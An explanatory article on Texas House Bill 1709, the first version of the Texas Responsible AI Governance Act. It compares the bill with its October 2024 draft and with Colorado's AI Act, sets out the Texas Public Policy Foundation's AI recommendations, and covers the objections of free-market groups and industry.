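# The Texas Public Policy Foundation and HB 1709, the First Version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act

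## What would the first version of the Texas AI bill have required?

State representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Tarrant County, filed House Bill 1709, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), on December 23, 2024. It would have placed duties on companies that build, supply or use AI systems for decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing or medical care, and it would have banned some uses of AI. The bill never became law. In March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with a much narrower bill, HB 149, which kept the name and took effect on January 1, 2026.

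The Texas Legislature holds a regular session only every second year, from January to about the beginning of June, so members do much of their drafting the year before. The 2025 session was due to open on January 14. On October 28, 2024, Capriglione sent a 41-page discussion draft to interested companies and groups, and eight weeks later he filed a revised version as HB 1709. The two texts differ a good deal, and some law firms' summaries of HB 1709 describe the October draft instead.

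The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) is an influential conservative think tank in Austin, with a technology program called Better Tech for Tomorrow. TPPF published its own AI proposals in November 2024, after the draft went out and before Capriglione filed the bill.

### The Colorado model

Capriglione took much of his bill's structure, and many whole sentences, from the Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024. The Colorado act concerned "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, employment, finances, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Its central duty was to use reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is roughly unlawful discrimination that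 arises from the use of an AI system. A company had to take the precautions that a sensible party would take against discrimination it could foresee.

Reasonable care is vague, so Colorado's legislators attached a list of concrete steps. A company that took them was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, calls this a "rebuttable presumption." A developer (the builder of a system) had to give its customers documentation. A deployer (the business using the system) had to adopt a risk management policy, notify the people affected, and complete a yearly impact assessment, which is a written review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it.

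The Colorado act never took effect because Polis signed a lighter replacement weeks before the act's June 30, 2026 start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies from January 1, 2027.

### Which systems counted as high-risk

Most of the Texas bill's duties applied only to high-risk systems. The filed bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defined these as AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. HB 1709 covered consequential decisions in thirteen fields, compared with eight in Colorado's law. It added criminal sentencing and parole, residential utilities, transportation, elections, and "constitutionally protected services or products," which the bill left undefined.

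The October draft and the filed bill differed widely on how much influence a system needed to have on a decision to count as high-risk. Under the October draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the system had to be a "contributing factor", which required only that someone intended the factor to be considered, alone or with other criteria. A credit score that a loan officer reads alongside nine other facts would have qualified. Under the filed bill, a system had to meet three conditions: the decision-maker considered the factor, the factor was likely to alter the outcome, and it was "weighed more heavily than any other factor".

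Colorado's test lay between these. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a substantial factor as one that an AI system generates, that assists in the decision and that can alter the outcome. This includes any AI prediction or recommendation used as a basis for the decision. So the filed Texas bill covered more fields than Colorado's act but less of the software used in each. A company could arguably have avoided coverage by giving its software slightly less weight than some other criterion, which an outsider would have found hard to check.

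Readers at the time could easily have missed the change. K&L Gates' *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers* (2025), published on January 13, and Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), published on January 23, both gave "contributing factor" as the test, weeks after Capriglione had dropped it. K&L Gates paired the old test with the filed bill's list of consequential decisions. Orrick concluded that Texas defined "high risk" more broadly than Colorado, which is true of the October draft, but in the filed bill only the list of fields was broader.

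Capriglione also rewrote the definition of algorithmic discrimination. Both versions begin with "any condition in which an artificial intelligence system when deployed creates" something unlawful, and both end by requiring a violation of state or federal law. They differ in the middle:

| October draft | HB 1709 as filed |
|---|---|
| "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group of individuals" | "unlawful discrimination of a protected classification" |
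| Names ten traits, from age and color to veteran status, and adds any other protected classification | Names no traits |

The October wording is the same as Colorado's, except that it omits two of Colorado's protected traits (limited English and reproductive health). Its most important word is "impact", which the filed bill dropped. In American discrimination law, "disparate impact" means that a neutral-looking rule falls harder on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The practical difference between the two versions may be smaller than it looks, because both covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and federal employment law, for one, already forbids some practices because of their effects. But the filed text left the whole question of impact to those other laws. Neither Texas version copied Colorado's exception for using AI to widen an applicant pool to increase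 diversity.

Small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, were one of two groups largely outside the bill. The agency sets a revenue or headcount limit for each industry, and in some industries a company with more than 1,000 employees still counts as small. Colorado was much stricter. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the policy and the impact assessment under certain conditions, but still had to use reasonable care.

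The other was developers of open-source AI, if they published the system's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and architecture, and took reasonable steps to keep it out of high-risk uses. The filed bill added a definition of open source that also required developers to describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Companies that release a model's weights but say little about its data would probably not have met that definition.

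### What developers, distributors and deployers had to do

All three would have had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. As in Colorado, a company that carried out its listed duties would have been presumed to have used reasonable care.

The bill would have required a developer to give each deployer a written "High-Risk Report" before handing over the system. The report would have covered proper and improper uses, known limitations that could lead to discrimination, performance measurements, a summary of the training data, and the steps taken to check that data for bias. The developer would have had 30 days to update the report after a substantial modification to the system. A developer with reason to believe that a system broke the rules would have had to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the developer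 knew or should have known of a discrimination risk, it would also have had to investigate and write to the attorney general. Developers of generative AI would have had to keep detailed records of their training data, following guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

HB 1709 would have required distributors, who put someone else's system on the market, to use reasonable care. Distributors had no duties in Colorado, and Orrick noted that Texas would be the first state to hold them to that standard. They would also have had to pull a system from the market if they had reason to know that it broke the rules. A distributor or deployer that put its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modified one, would have taken on all the duties of a developer.

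The deployer's main task was the impact assessment, due every year and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. It had to state:

- the system's purpose, benefits and context of use
- any foreseeable discrimination risk, and what the deployer had done about it
- the data going in and the results coming out, including any data used to customize the system
- performance measures and known limitations
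- what the deployer told consumers, how it monitored the system, and its cybersecurity measures

The bill would have required deployers to keep these records for three years after they last used the system. An assessment written for another law could have met the requirement if it was similar enough. Deployers and developers would both have needed a risk management policy before deployment, and a deployer would have had to suspend any system it had reason to think was out of compliance.

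The bill would have required companies to give each consumer a plain-language notice before or during any interaction with a high-risk system meant to interact with consumers. The notice would have had to tell consumers that they were dealing with AI and explain the system's purpose, the decision at stake, the factors in that decision, the part humans played, and how to reach the deployer. Colorado's law did not require companies to tell people they were dealing with AI when this was obvious. The Texas bill had no such exception, though as filed it let companies put the details on a linked web page.

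### Banned uses, the sandbox and the council

Colorado's act banned no uses of AI. HB 1709 had six prohibitions, several of them close to those in the European Union's AI Act, and they applied whether or not a system was high-risk:

- manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behavior or personal characteristics
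- identifying specific individuals with systems built on biometric data, such as face geometry, and images gathered from the internet
- inferring sensitive traits such as race, religion or political opinion from biometric data
- exploiting a person's race, age, disability or social situation to distort their behavior harmfully
- producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes

Capriglione narrowed some of these bans after October. The draft banned any system "capable" of inferring sensitive traits from biometrics, while the filed bill banned only systems with that specific purpose. But he kept the word "capable" in the ban on sexual imagery. Read literally, that ban could cover a general-purpose image generator even if its maker had tried to prevent such output.

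The bill would have created a regulatory sandbox, a program that suspends some rules while a company tests a product. Participants could have tested a system for up to 36 months, reporting every quarter to the state's Department of Information Resources. The bill's bans would still have applied to them.

The bill would also have set up an Artificial Intelligence Council attached to the governor's office, with eight voting members from the public and two non-voting legislators. The council could advise state agencies, recommend changes to the law and adopt rules, including standards for "ethical" AI development. Unlike the October draft, the filed bill also tasked the council with investigating regulatory capture (undue influence by companies over the rules that govern them) and looking for tools that technology companies use to censor competitors or users.

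### Enforcement, and what changed after October

The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have ordered a company to hand over its risk policy and impact assessments. Before suing, the attorney general would have had to give 30 days' written notice. A developer or deployer that fixed the problem during this cure period, documented the fix and changed its internal policies where necessary would have escaped penalty. The provisions on fines named only developers and deployers, so a distributor would apparently have risked a court order and the state's legal costs but no fine.

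| | October draft | HB 1709 as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Human oversight of decisions | Deployer assigns trained people with authority | No such duty |
| Deployer's report of discrimination | Within 10 days, even if discrimination is only likely | As soon as practicable, once it has occurred |
| Emotion recognition | Banned without express consent | No ban |
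| Lawsuits by individuals | Over banned uses only, without damages | None |
| Fine per uncured violation | $5,000 to $10,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Fine per banned use | $40,000 to $100,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Fine per day of continued violation | $1,000 to $20,000 | $2,000 to $40,000 |

The duties became lighter, but the fines increased, rising tenfold for ordinary violations. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum fine under Colorado's replacement law at $20,000 per violation, less than half the Texas minimum.

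Accounts of the bill also get the private right of action wrong. Orrick listed it as part of TRAIGA in late January 2025, but only the October draft included it. That draft let a consumer ask a court to declare a banned use unlawful and order it stopped, and recover legal fees. The filed bill gave people a right to "appeal" a high-risk system's decision and a right to an explanation of the system's role, both only where the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It did not specify who would hear the appeal. Colorado's act gave individuals stronger rights on this point, letting them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, have a human review the decision.

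HB 1709 was tougher on regulated industries than Colorado's AI law, which treated many banks and insurers as compliant if they were already subject to comparable rules. HB 1709 had no equivalent exemption.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Texas grocery chain with 2,000 employees buys a program that ranks job applicants, and neither the chain nor the program's maker counts as a small business.

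Under the filed bill, whether the program is high-risk depends on how the chain uses it. If 400 people apply and managers read only the top 20 files, the program is high-risk, because the ranking outweighs everything else for the other 380. If managers read every file and treat the rank as one of several equal considerations, the program is not high-risk. It would be high-risk either way under the October draft, and very likely under Colorado's act.

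The text of HB 1709 does not settle whether it covered employment decisions. The bill protected "consumers", and the filed version excluded anyone acting in a "commercial or employment context". (The October draft had counted any Texas resident as a consumer.) Greenberg Traurig, writing about HB 149, which has the same definition, concluded that employment uses fall outside the law. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, read HB 1709 the other way and told Texas employers to expect significant consequences. The bill's list of consequential decisions includes "employment or an employment opportunity", which would have almost no effect if job applicants could not be consumers.

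If the bill did reach hiring, the maker would have had to:

- assess the discrimination risks and adopt a risk management policy before release
- give the chain a High-Risk Report, explaining for instance that the program suits hourly store jobs but not management posts, and that it learned from past hiring records
- supply what the chain needed for its impact assessment
- on learning that the program marked down older applicants, investigate with the chain, inform the attorney general, and correct or recall the product

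The chain would have had to:

- adopt its own risk management policy before using the program
- complete an impact assessment every year and keep the records
- give applicants the notice, if they dealt with the program directly (through an online application form, say); a ranking tool that runs unseen in the back office might have escaped this duty, whereas Colorado required notice in both cases
- suspend the program if it had reason to think it broke the rules, and tell the maker
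- report any discrimination it discovered to the authorities and to the applicants affected

If the chain retrained the program on its own past hires in a way that raised the risk of discrimination, it would also have had to meet the developer's duties.

If the chain skipped both the impact assessment and the notices, and ignored the attorney general's 30-day warning, it would owe between $100,000 and $200,000, counting one violation for each neglected duty. The bill does not define how to count violations, and counting one per applicant would produce a far larger fine. If the chain continued for 30 days after a finding against it, daily fines would add between $60,000 and $1.2 million. The maker would face the same scale of fines for failing to supply its report. Under the October draft, the chain's two uncorrected violations would have cost it $10,000 to $20,000 before daily fines. In either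 case, the money would go to the state, and a rejected applicant who wanted compensation would have had to sue under existing employment discrimination law.

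## What did TPPF say while the first version was under debate?

In late 2024, TPPF argued that Texas should pass a broad AI law in its next session, and it recommended many of the duties that Capriglione wrote into HB 1709. But it discussed AI legislation in general, and no known TPPF statement names HB 1709 or comments on the October draft.

Zach Whiting, policy director of the foundation's Better Tech for Tomorrow program, and David Dunmoyer, its campaign director, spoke for the foundation on AI, and both began doing so before the draft existed. In June 2024 Dunmoyer told the Houston radio station KTRH, for its *Intel Briefing*, that California was writing diversity mandates into AI systems, while Texas wanted to protect people without "regulating AI and emerging tech out of existence." A foundation op-ed drew the same contrast, accusing California and the Biden administration of "spectacular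 failure" and praising Texas for stepping in.

On October 1, 2024, four weeks before the draft was released, Whiting testified to the House select committee on AI, which Capriglione chaired. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) lists him as speaking "on" policy recommendations, the neutral category, because the committee had no bill before it. His theme was the need for "responsible guardrails", according to the one-line summary in the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF's Zach Whiting Testimony Before House Artificial Intelligence Select Committee*.

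### The argument from human dignity

TPPF published its fullest statement the next month. In *Promise and Peril*, Whiting and Dunmoyer (2024) devoted more than 120 pages to the history of AI, its uses in fields such as medicine, policing and lending, and the laws that other governments had passed, before advising Texas lawmakers on what to do. TPPF called the paper "intellectual ammunition for lawmakers" in a notice to the press.

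The chapters on state laws and policy recommendations do not mention Capriglione's draft. They treat a comprehensive Texas bill as still to come from the legislature's committees and working groups, and they mention Capriglione only as an author of the 2023 law that set up the state's AI Advisory Council and as the council's co-chair. Timing may explain this. Whiting and Dunmoyer cite a web page they looked up on October 29, the day after Capriglione sent out his draft, so they were probably finishing a long paper just as the draft arrived. Their paper is best read as a statement of principles made in parallel with the draft.

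TPPF starts from the view that technology is a tool and must serve people. It considers AI good when it helps people do things and bad when it surpasses or replaces them. TPPF takes seriously the possibility of machines more intelligent than any human and says they could present a serious risk to humanity, but it also warns lawmakers not to let either gloom or utopian hopes drive policy.

Whiting and Dunmoyer based their case for acting early on what happened with social media, smart devices and biometrics. They argued that legislators left these industries alone until the harm to consumers was plain, and that by then the companies had grown large enough to resist regulation. They did not expect the industry to restrain itself this time. They quoted the brief AI principles of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and wondered whether the companies intended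 to follow them or would rather lobby for a federal law they could shape to keep startups out.

This position is unusual for a foundation that describes itself as a free-market research institute. It led Whiting and Dunmoyer to conclude that "Texas must act in the 89th Legislature", the session that opened in January 2025. They wanted one comprehensive law, enforced by a single office, and thought other states would copy it. They considered adding AI to existing statutes on fraud, elections and child abuse material instead, but feared that this would miss some areas and leave enforcement scattered.

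The appeal to dignity explains why they wanted a law and is directly relevant to which uses they would ban. It is much less useful for deciding whether a company should write an impact assessment or how long it should have to fix a violation. For those details they relied mostly on the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, a 2023 law that gives people rights over their personal data, and on the AI laws of Colorado and the European Union.

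### How the recommendations compare with HB 1709

Whiting and Dunmoyer proposed to regulate AI by level of risk, with safeguards for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, heavier duties for high-risk systems, and bans on a few uses. HB 1709 had the high-risk duties and the bans.

| | Whiting and Dunmoyer | HB 1709 as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documents | Statement of intended uses | High-Risk Report, including proper and improper uses |
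| Deployer's risk program | Standardized policy and program | Risk management policy, for developers too |
| Impact assessments | Yes, by deployers | Yes, by deployers, every year |
| Reports of harm | Central system run by the developer, and a process at each deployer | Deployer reports discrimination to the authorities and those affected |
| Notice | Whenever people interact with AI, ideally followed by consent | For high-risk systems that interact with consumers; no consent needed |
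| Appeal | Yes, "human-driven" | Yes, for some harmful decisions; no human reviewer specified |
| Audits | Yes, ideally by third parties | None |
| General-purpose AI | "Minimum safeguards" | No separate category |
| Banned uses | Eight examples | Six bans |
| Time to fix violations | Yes, length not given | 30 days |
| Presumption of compliance | For following certain standards | For carrying out the bill's own duties |
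| Sandbox | Lawmakers should consider it | Yes, for up to 36 months |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, under consumer protection law | Attorney general, plus licensing agencies for banned uses |
| Lawsuits by individuals | None | None |

The large overlap does not show that either Capriglione or TPPF worked from the other's ideas. Capriglione took most of his bill's structure from Colorado's act, which Whiting and Dunmoyer had also studied closely. The two lists of banned uses probably look alike because both follow the EU's AI Act.

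#### Where TPPF asked for more

HB 1709 fell furthest short of Whiting and Dunmoyer's proposals on audits. They wanted AI systems to be audited, called outside auditors the "gold standard", and proposed an independent channel for complaints to help decide which systems to examine first. The bill let a deployer hire a third party to write its impact assessment but did not require an outsider to check the result. The attorney general could demand the assessment only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

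Whiting and Dunmoyer's evidence suggests that an audit rule would be hard to make work. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. The paper cites a Cornell University study of 391 employers' websites, which found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law also requires. The law covers only tools that substantially help with hiring decisions, so it is unclear from these numbers how many employers broke it. But the researchers concluded that most employers had made it practically impossible for job seekers to learn about their rights. New York's fines are at most $500 for a first offense and $1,500 for later ones. TPPF proposed "strong financial penalties", but the paper gives no figures.

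TPPF thought people should know whenever they are dealing with AI, and preferably that companies should also have to get their consent. Under a consent rule, the grocery chain in the earlier example would have had to ask applicants before letting its software deal with them. HB 1709 required the chain only to inform them, and only if the software was high-risk. Whiting and Dunmoyer worried about burdening users, though, and wanted the process to take few clicks.

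They also wanted people to have the right to see, correct and delete their data, and to keep it out of AI training. HB 1709 would have amended the state's privacy act to grant some of this. The Texas Legislature's filed text gives consumers a right to know whether an AI system uses their personal data and for what purpose, and a right to opt out of the sale of that data for use in AI. The opt-out apparently would not have applied to a company that trained a model on data it had collected itself, because that involves no sale.

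For general-purpose systems, Whiting and Dunmoyer pointed to the EU's privacy, safety and transparency rules and to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), without choosing among them. HB 1709 mostly did not regulate such systems unless someone used them for consequential decisions. It specifically exempted chatbots that only answer questions or give customer service, if they had an acceptable use policy against harmful content and were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The bill's bans would still have applied.

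Six of the eight uses that Whiting and Dunmoyer would have banned correspond roughly to HB 1709's six prohibitions. The other two are "certain predictive analytics", which they do not define in their recommendations, and emotion recognition in schools or workplaces. The October draft's ban on emotion recognition had been broader than the one TPPF proposed, but Capriglione dropped it before filing HB 1709. Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, still listed the ban when it reported the filing. TPPF was more lenient than the bill in one respect, because it suggested that lawmakers might consider exceptions for police work on matters such as missing persons and human trafficking. HB 1709's bans contained no such exceptions.

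#### Where the bill went further

HB 1709 would have placed duties on distributors, while Whiting and Dunmoyer discussed only developers and deployers. The bill would have required social media platforms and other digital services to have their advertisers agree to terms against discriminatory or prohibited AI. It would also have created a state council with power to make rules. TPPF's recommendations did not include such a council.

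TPPF wanted a single enforcer, the consumer protection division of the attorney general's office, which had set up a dedicated privacy team in June 2024. HB 1709 would have given the attorney general the main role, but if a license holder engaged in a banned use of AI, the state agency that issued the license could also have suspended or revoked it and imposed penalties of up to $100,000.

The two proposals also differed in how a company could show it had acted responsibly. Whiting and Dunmoyer suggested a presumption of compliance for any developer or deployer that followed certain standards from industry or from bodies such as NIST. A company with a good NIST-based program might then have been protected even if it had missed some paperwork. Under HB 1709, a company got the presumption by carrying out the duties listed in the bill, and NIST's guidance was only one of several factors in judging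 whether the company's risk policy was reasonable.

#### Lawsuits by individuals

TPPF disagreed most clearly with the October draft's provision allowing limited consumer lawsuits. Whiting and Dunmoyer advised against any private right of action, saying it could clog the courts and would undo decades of Texas efforts to limit lawsuits. Capriglione removed the provision before he filed HB 1709, so the filed bill was consistent with the paper on this point.

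Nothing shows that TPPF brought about the change. The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, reported that every business group that responded to the draft had requested the removal. TCJL was less happy with the consumer appeal that Capriglione added instead. It expected consumers who disliked a company's answer to complain to the attorney general, which could lead to an investigation and very large fines. Whiting and Dunmoyer seem not to have shared this concern, since they recommended both an appeal process and enforcement by the attorney general.

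### What TPPF left open

Whiting and Dunmoyer wrote that the use of a risk-based approach by the EU and Colorado "is not an endorsement of their laws". They also told Texas lawmakers not to copy the heaviest requirements of the EU's act and of SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. As they describe it, SB 1047 would have required developers to determine that such a model was safe before training it and to be able to shut it down completely. They objected to burdensome disclosure and reporting duties that apply before a company trains a system or puts it on the market.

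It is unclear how far that objection would have applied to HB 1709. The bill did not regulate training as SB 1047 would have, but it required the developer's risk policy and High-Risk Report before a customer could use the system. Whiting and Dunmoyer recommended similar documents but did not specify when these should be due or how much detail would make them too burdensome.

The paper's summary calls for "light-touch" guardrails, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation's press release announcing the paper, *TPPF Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for State AI Regulation*, repeats the phrase. Later in the paper, Whiting and Dunmoyer want any Texas AI bill to be "the strongest consumer protection bill in the nation". Both opponents and supporters of HB 1709 could have quoted the paper, but its list of duties better fits the call for strong consumer protection.

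TPPF also left some of the most disputed questions to the legislature. It expected definitions to be a major obstacle, and it asked whether the duties should cover all businesses or only large ones but did not answer. It quoted Colorado's "substantial factor" test for high-risk systems but did not recommend a test for Texas, although the strictness of that test was among the biggest differences between the October draft and the filed bill.

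Whiting and Dunmoyer reported that Governor Polis had signed Colorado's act with reservations because it regulated the results of AI use whether or not anyone meant to discriminate. They did not say whether they agreed with him. Their own recommendations call for protection against discrimination without limiting it to intentional discrimination. That limit became central when Capriglione rewrote his bill in 2025.

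### On stage with the bill's author

On November 21, 2024, TPPF and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy, co-hosted a lunchtime panel on AI policy at TPPF's offices in Austin. According to the invitation (Texas Public Policy Foundation, 2024), the panel would discuss what AI could do for the Texas economy and how it could help "shrink government". The invitation listed Dunmoyer as moderator and four speakers: Capriglione, Whiting, the state's chief information officer Amanda Crawford, and Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation.

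Texas Scorecard reported that Whiting opened the event by arguing that Texas should lead on AI policy and not wait for Congress. Capriglione said it was difficult to write a bill that both the public and technology companies could accept, since "the red lines on what people want sometimes contradict with one another." He hoped to produce a model for other Republican states. Dunmoyer said that TPPF would work to give Texas "the strongest, most pro-innovation, pro-consumer AI bill in the country."

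Dunmoyer's remark is the closest thing to an endorsement of Capriglione's project from this period, but it expressed a hope about the final bill. Capriglione told the audience he was still drafting. His October draft had been with interested groups for more than three weeks, and Texas Scorecard's report quotes no one from TPPF on its contents.

Capriglione filed HB 1709 a month later. Texas Scorecard's article on the filing mentioned the TPPF panel and repeated Capriglione's remark about red lines, but included no comment from the foundation.

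In early 2025, Whiting again shared a stage with Capriglione, this time at TPPF's policy summit, along with state senator Charles Schwertner. In its description of the session, TPPF complained of a "minefield of bad state and local policies" and inaction in Washington. It credited Texas lawmakers with "proactively advancing solutions to place necessary guardrails without hindering innovation." This was favorable to the lawmakers' effort, which Capriglione led in the House, but the description doesn't name a bill.

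TPPF had opportunities to take a side in public, but it did not sign the coalition letter that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published against the October draft. The Foundation for American Innovation, TPPF's partner for the November panel, was more openly critical. In January 2025, its *Texas Plows Ahead* called HB 1709 the toughest AI bill yet in the country with a realistic chance of passing, and found that it kept most of the October draft's basic flaws.

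TPPF may have given Capriglione its views on the text privately, as TCJL did when it sent him detailed comments on the draft. TPPF became less reticent in public later in the session. By May 2025, Dunmoyer was speaking to reporters in favor of a Texas AI bill, in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), but by then the bill was HB 149.

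## What did free-market groups and industry object to, and what were the replies?

In late 2024, 24 people, nearly all from free-market groups, wrote to Texas lawmakers to oppose Capriglione's October draft. They included Americans for Tax Reform president Grover Norquist, two officials of Americans for Prosperity, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. Several others worked for think tanks in other states, such as Minnesota and Oklahoma. Nobody from TPPF signed, and neither did any technology company or trade association. The copy Texas Policy Research posted is undated, but the signatories called the bill a draft, so they probably wrote before Capriglione filed it on December 23.

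R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* argued that compliance costs and penalties would drive investment away, that the draft did too little to protect open-source projects, and that it followed a "blue-state model". The signatories wanted Texas to apply its current laws to AI and add as little as possible, as they thought Utah had done. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Face Decision on Comprehensive AI Regulation* describes Utah's approach as a mix of existing law, voluntary good practice and partnerships with industry. Norquist said in a statement published by Americans for Tax Reform that Utah "often does a much better job" of living up to its conservative reputation. But the signatories did not explain how Utah's approach would help someone like a borrower whom a lender's software had unfairly turned down.

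Capriglione presented his bill as friendly to business. In his October 28 email to interested groups, reproduced in TCJL's *AI*, he wrote that he had worked with more than 300 industry experts, legislators and staff. In his press release on HB 1709, quoted in Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence*, he said the bill "ensures we embrace innovation while safeguarding public trust".

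More detailed criticism appeared in January and February 2025. Some of it was still aimed at provisions that Capriglione had already removed.

### Costs for small and growing companies

The letter's signatories warned that the draft would hurt small businesses most, which would favor "Big Tech". They did not mention the draft's exemption for small businesses, although Capriglione had pointed it out in his email. HB 1709 kept the exemption.

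Later critics had a better argument, about companies that outgrow the small-business exemption. The Reason Foundation, in *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas*, argued that the exemption did little for mid-sized firms or for startups hoping to expand. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs a legal AI company, made a similar point in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025). He added that young companies would have to work out whether they qualified and prepare for losing the exemption.

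Neither estimated the cost of compliance, but the text of HB 1709 gives their argument some support. The bill set no grace period for a company that crossed the size limit. It let smaller companies write simpler risk management policies, but the minimum fine for an uncorrected violation was $50,000 for both a firm just over the limit and Google.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported HB 1709, defended the bill's fines in *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (2025). It argued that companies with revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars would treat smaller fines as a cost of doing business, and that a company could avoid a fine by fixing the problem within 30 days.

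The coalition also argued that the bill would help smaller firms, because large developers were pushing liability for AI errors onto the businesses that used their products. The bill's filed text partly supports this. Its definition of a deployer has no size limit, so a large developer would apparently have owed a High-Risk Report even to a small customer, which would have had no duties of its own. But the coalition overstated the protection when it promised deployers that they could operate "without fear of getting sued". The bill's presumption of reasonable care applied only to duties under the bill, and people could still have sued under other laws.

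### Laws that already forbid discrimination

Hodan Omaar, who works on policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought HB 1709 repeated existing law. In the Fortune article *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, Meyer (2025) quoted Omaar as saying that federal and state discrimination laws already applied to AI, so the bill would add "a third layer of regulation". Meyer reported that ITIF's funders include Alphabet and Microsoft, both of which develop AI. Thierer had made the same argument three days after the October draft came out, in a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Consumer group finds flaws in ‘woke’ Texas AI bill*. He wrote that discrimination was "already flatly illegal".

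The critics were right that the bill would not have outlawed any new kind of discrimination. It would have added a duty to look for discrimination in advance and keep a written record of the search. Whether that is worth the cost depends largely on how much discrimination by software now goes unnoticed, and neither side offered an estimate. Omaar doubted that the paperwork would help. In a January remark quoted in Biometric Update's *Texas charts independent path on AI regulation, awaits governor's okay*, Omaar criticized the bill for "prioritizing bureaucratic hurdles over meaningful progress in fairness and accountability."

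The Transparency Coalition replied that current laws focus on intentional discrimination and miss software that disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. This is a weak reply, because HB 1709 applied only to discrimination that was already illegal. Federal employment law already covers some unintentional discrimination, and where other laws do not, the bill would not have filled the gap. The coalition also said the bill would protect people whom software marked down for living in a rural ZIP code or having a certain credit score, but neither is usually a protected trait.

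The Insurance Council of Texas, a trade association for more than 400 insurers, gave the most specific account of the overlap. It told Capriglione that it shared his goal of preventing unfair discrimination, but that the state's Insurance Code already forbade it, whatever tools an insurer used. The code also lets insurers charge more for higher risks, and car insurers may take a driver's age into account. The October draft listed age as a protected trait without mentioning this exception. The draft would probably have allowed such pricing, since it covered only unlawful differences in treatment, but an insurer might not have wanted to rely on that reading.

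The Insurance Council's stronger complaint was that the draft would also have put insurers' use of AI under the attorney general and a new state council, which both lacked the Texas Department of Insurance's experience of insurance. The department already had the power to examine how insurers used AI. The Insurance Council asked for an exemption like those in comparable bills elsewhere. Capriglione removed the list of traits before he filed HB 1709, but he did not add the exemption.

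In TPPF's November 2024 paper, Whiting and Dunmoyer had answered the argument that existing laws already regulated AI. They quoted a privacy lawyer who held this view and noted that several federal agencies agreed. Even if this was true, they wrote, it left a "tangled, even unworkable mess" of state and federal laws, some civil and some criminal, some enforced by agencies and others by courts. Nobody could say with confidence who was liable when an AI system caused harm, who would enforce the law or what the penalty would be. They thought legislators, not judges, should settle these questions.

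That argument supports having one clear statute, which HB 1709 would not have provided. The bill would have overridden local rules on high-risk systems but left existing discrimination laws and the agencies that enforce them in place, so Omaar was right to call it another layer. A lender whose software discriminated could have faced action by the Texas attorney general under HB 1709 and a separate case under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

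### Waiting for Congress

Omaar also argued that rules this broad, if the country needed them at all, should come from the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back a national AI strategy. The letter's signatories pointed out that Governor Polis had urged Congress to set a federal standard when he signed Colorado's AI act.

TPPF had expected this argument. Whiting and Dunmoyer agreed that uniform rules would be better but called industry's case for waiting "unpersuasive". They had found it unpersuasive in earlier fights over data privacy and children's online safety too. Congress had failed to pass comprehensive reforms on either subject, or on AI. Whiting and Dunmoyer expected other states to copy Texas, which would make the rules uniform. The Transparency Coalition also thought national agreement often starts in the states, and noted that neither party had passed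 an AI law in Congress.

This prediction looks optimistic because Capriglione had changed Colorado's test for high-risk systems, its list of fields and its exemptions. A company working in both states would have had to check each product against both laws, even if one impact assessment could have served for both. Colorado then gave up its own model in 2026. If HB 1709 had passed and taken effect in September 2025, as Capriglione proposed, the two states would have had different models within a year.

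Some critics suspected an outside group had organized the states' efforts. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote about HB 1709 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation republished the opening of his essay as *Texas Plows Ahead*. Ball traced the bill to a working group of state lawmakers convened by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), which he called a progressive nonprofit bent on importing European-style law. The Reason Foundation wrote that this group had backed the bill.

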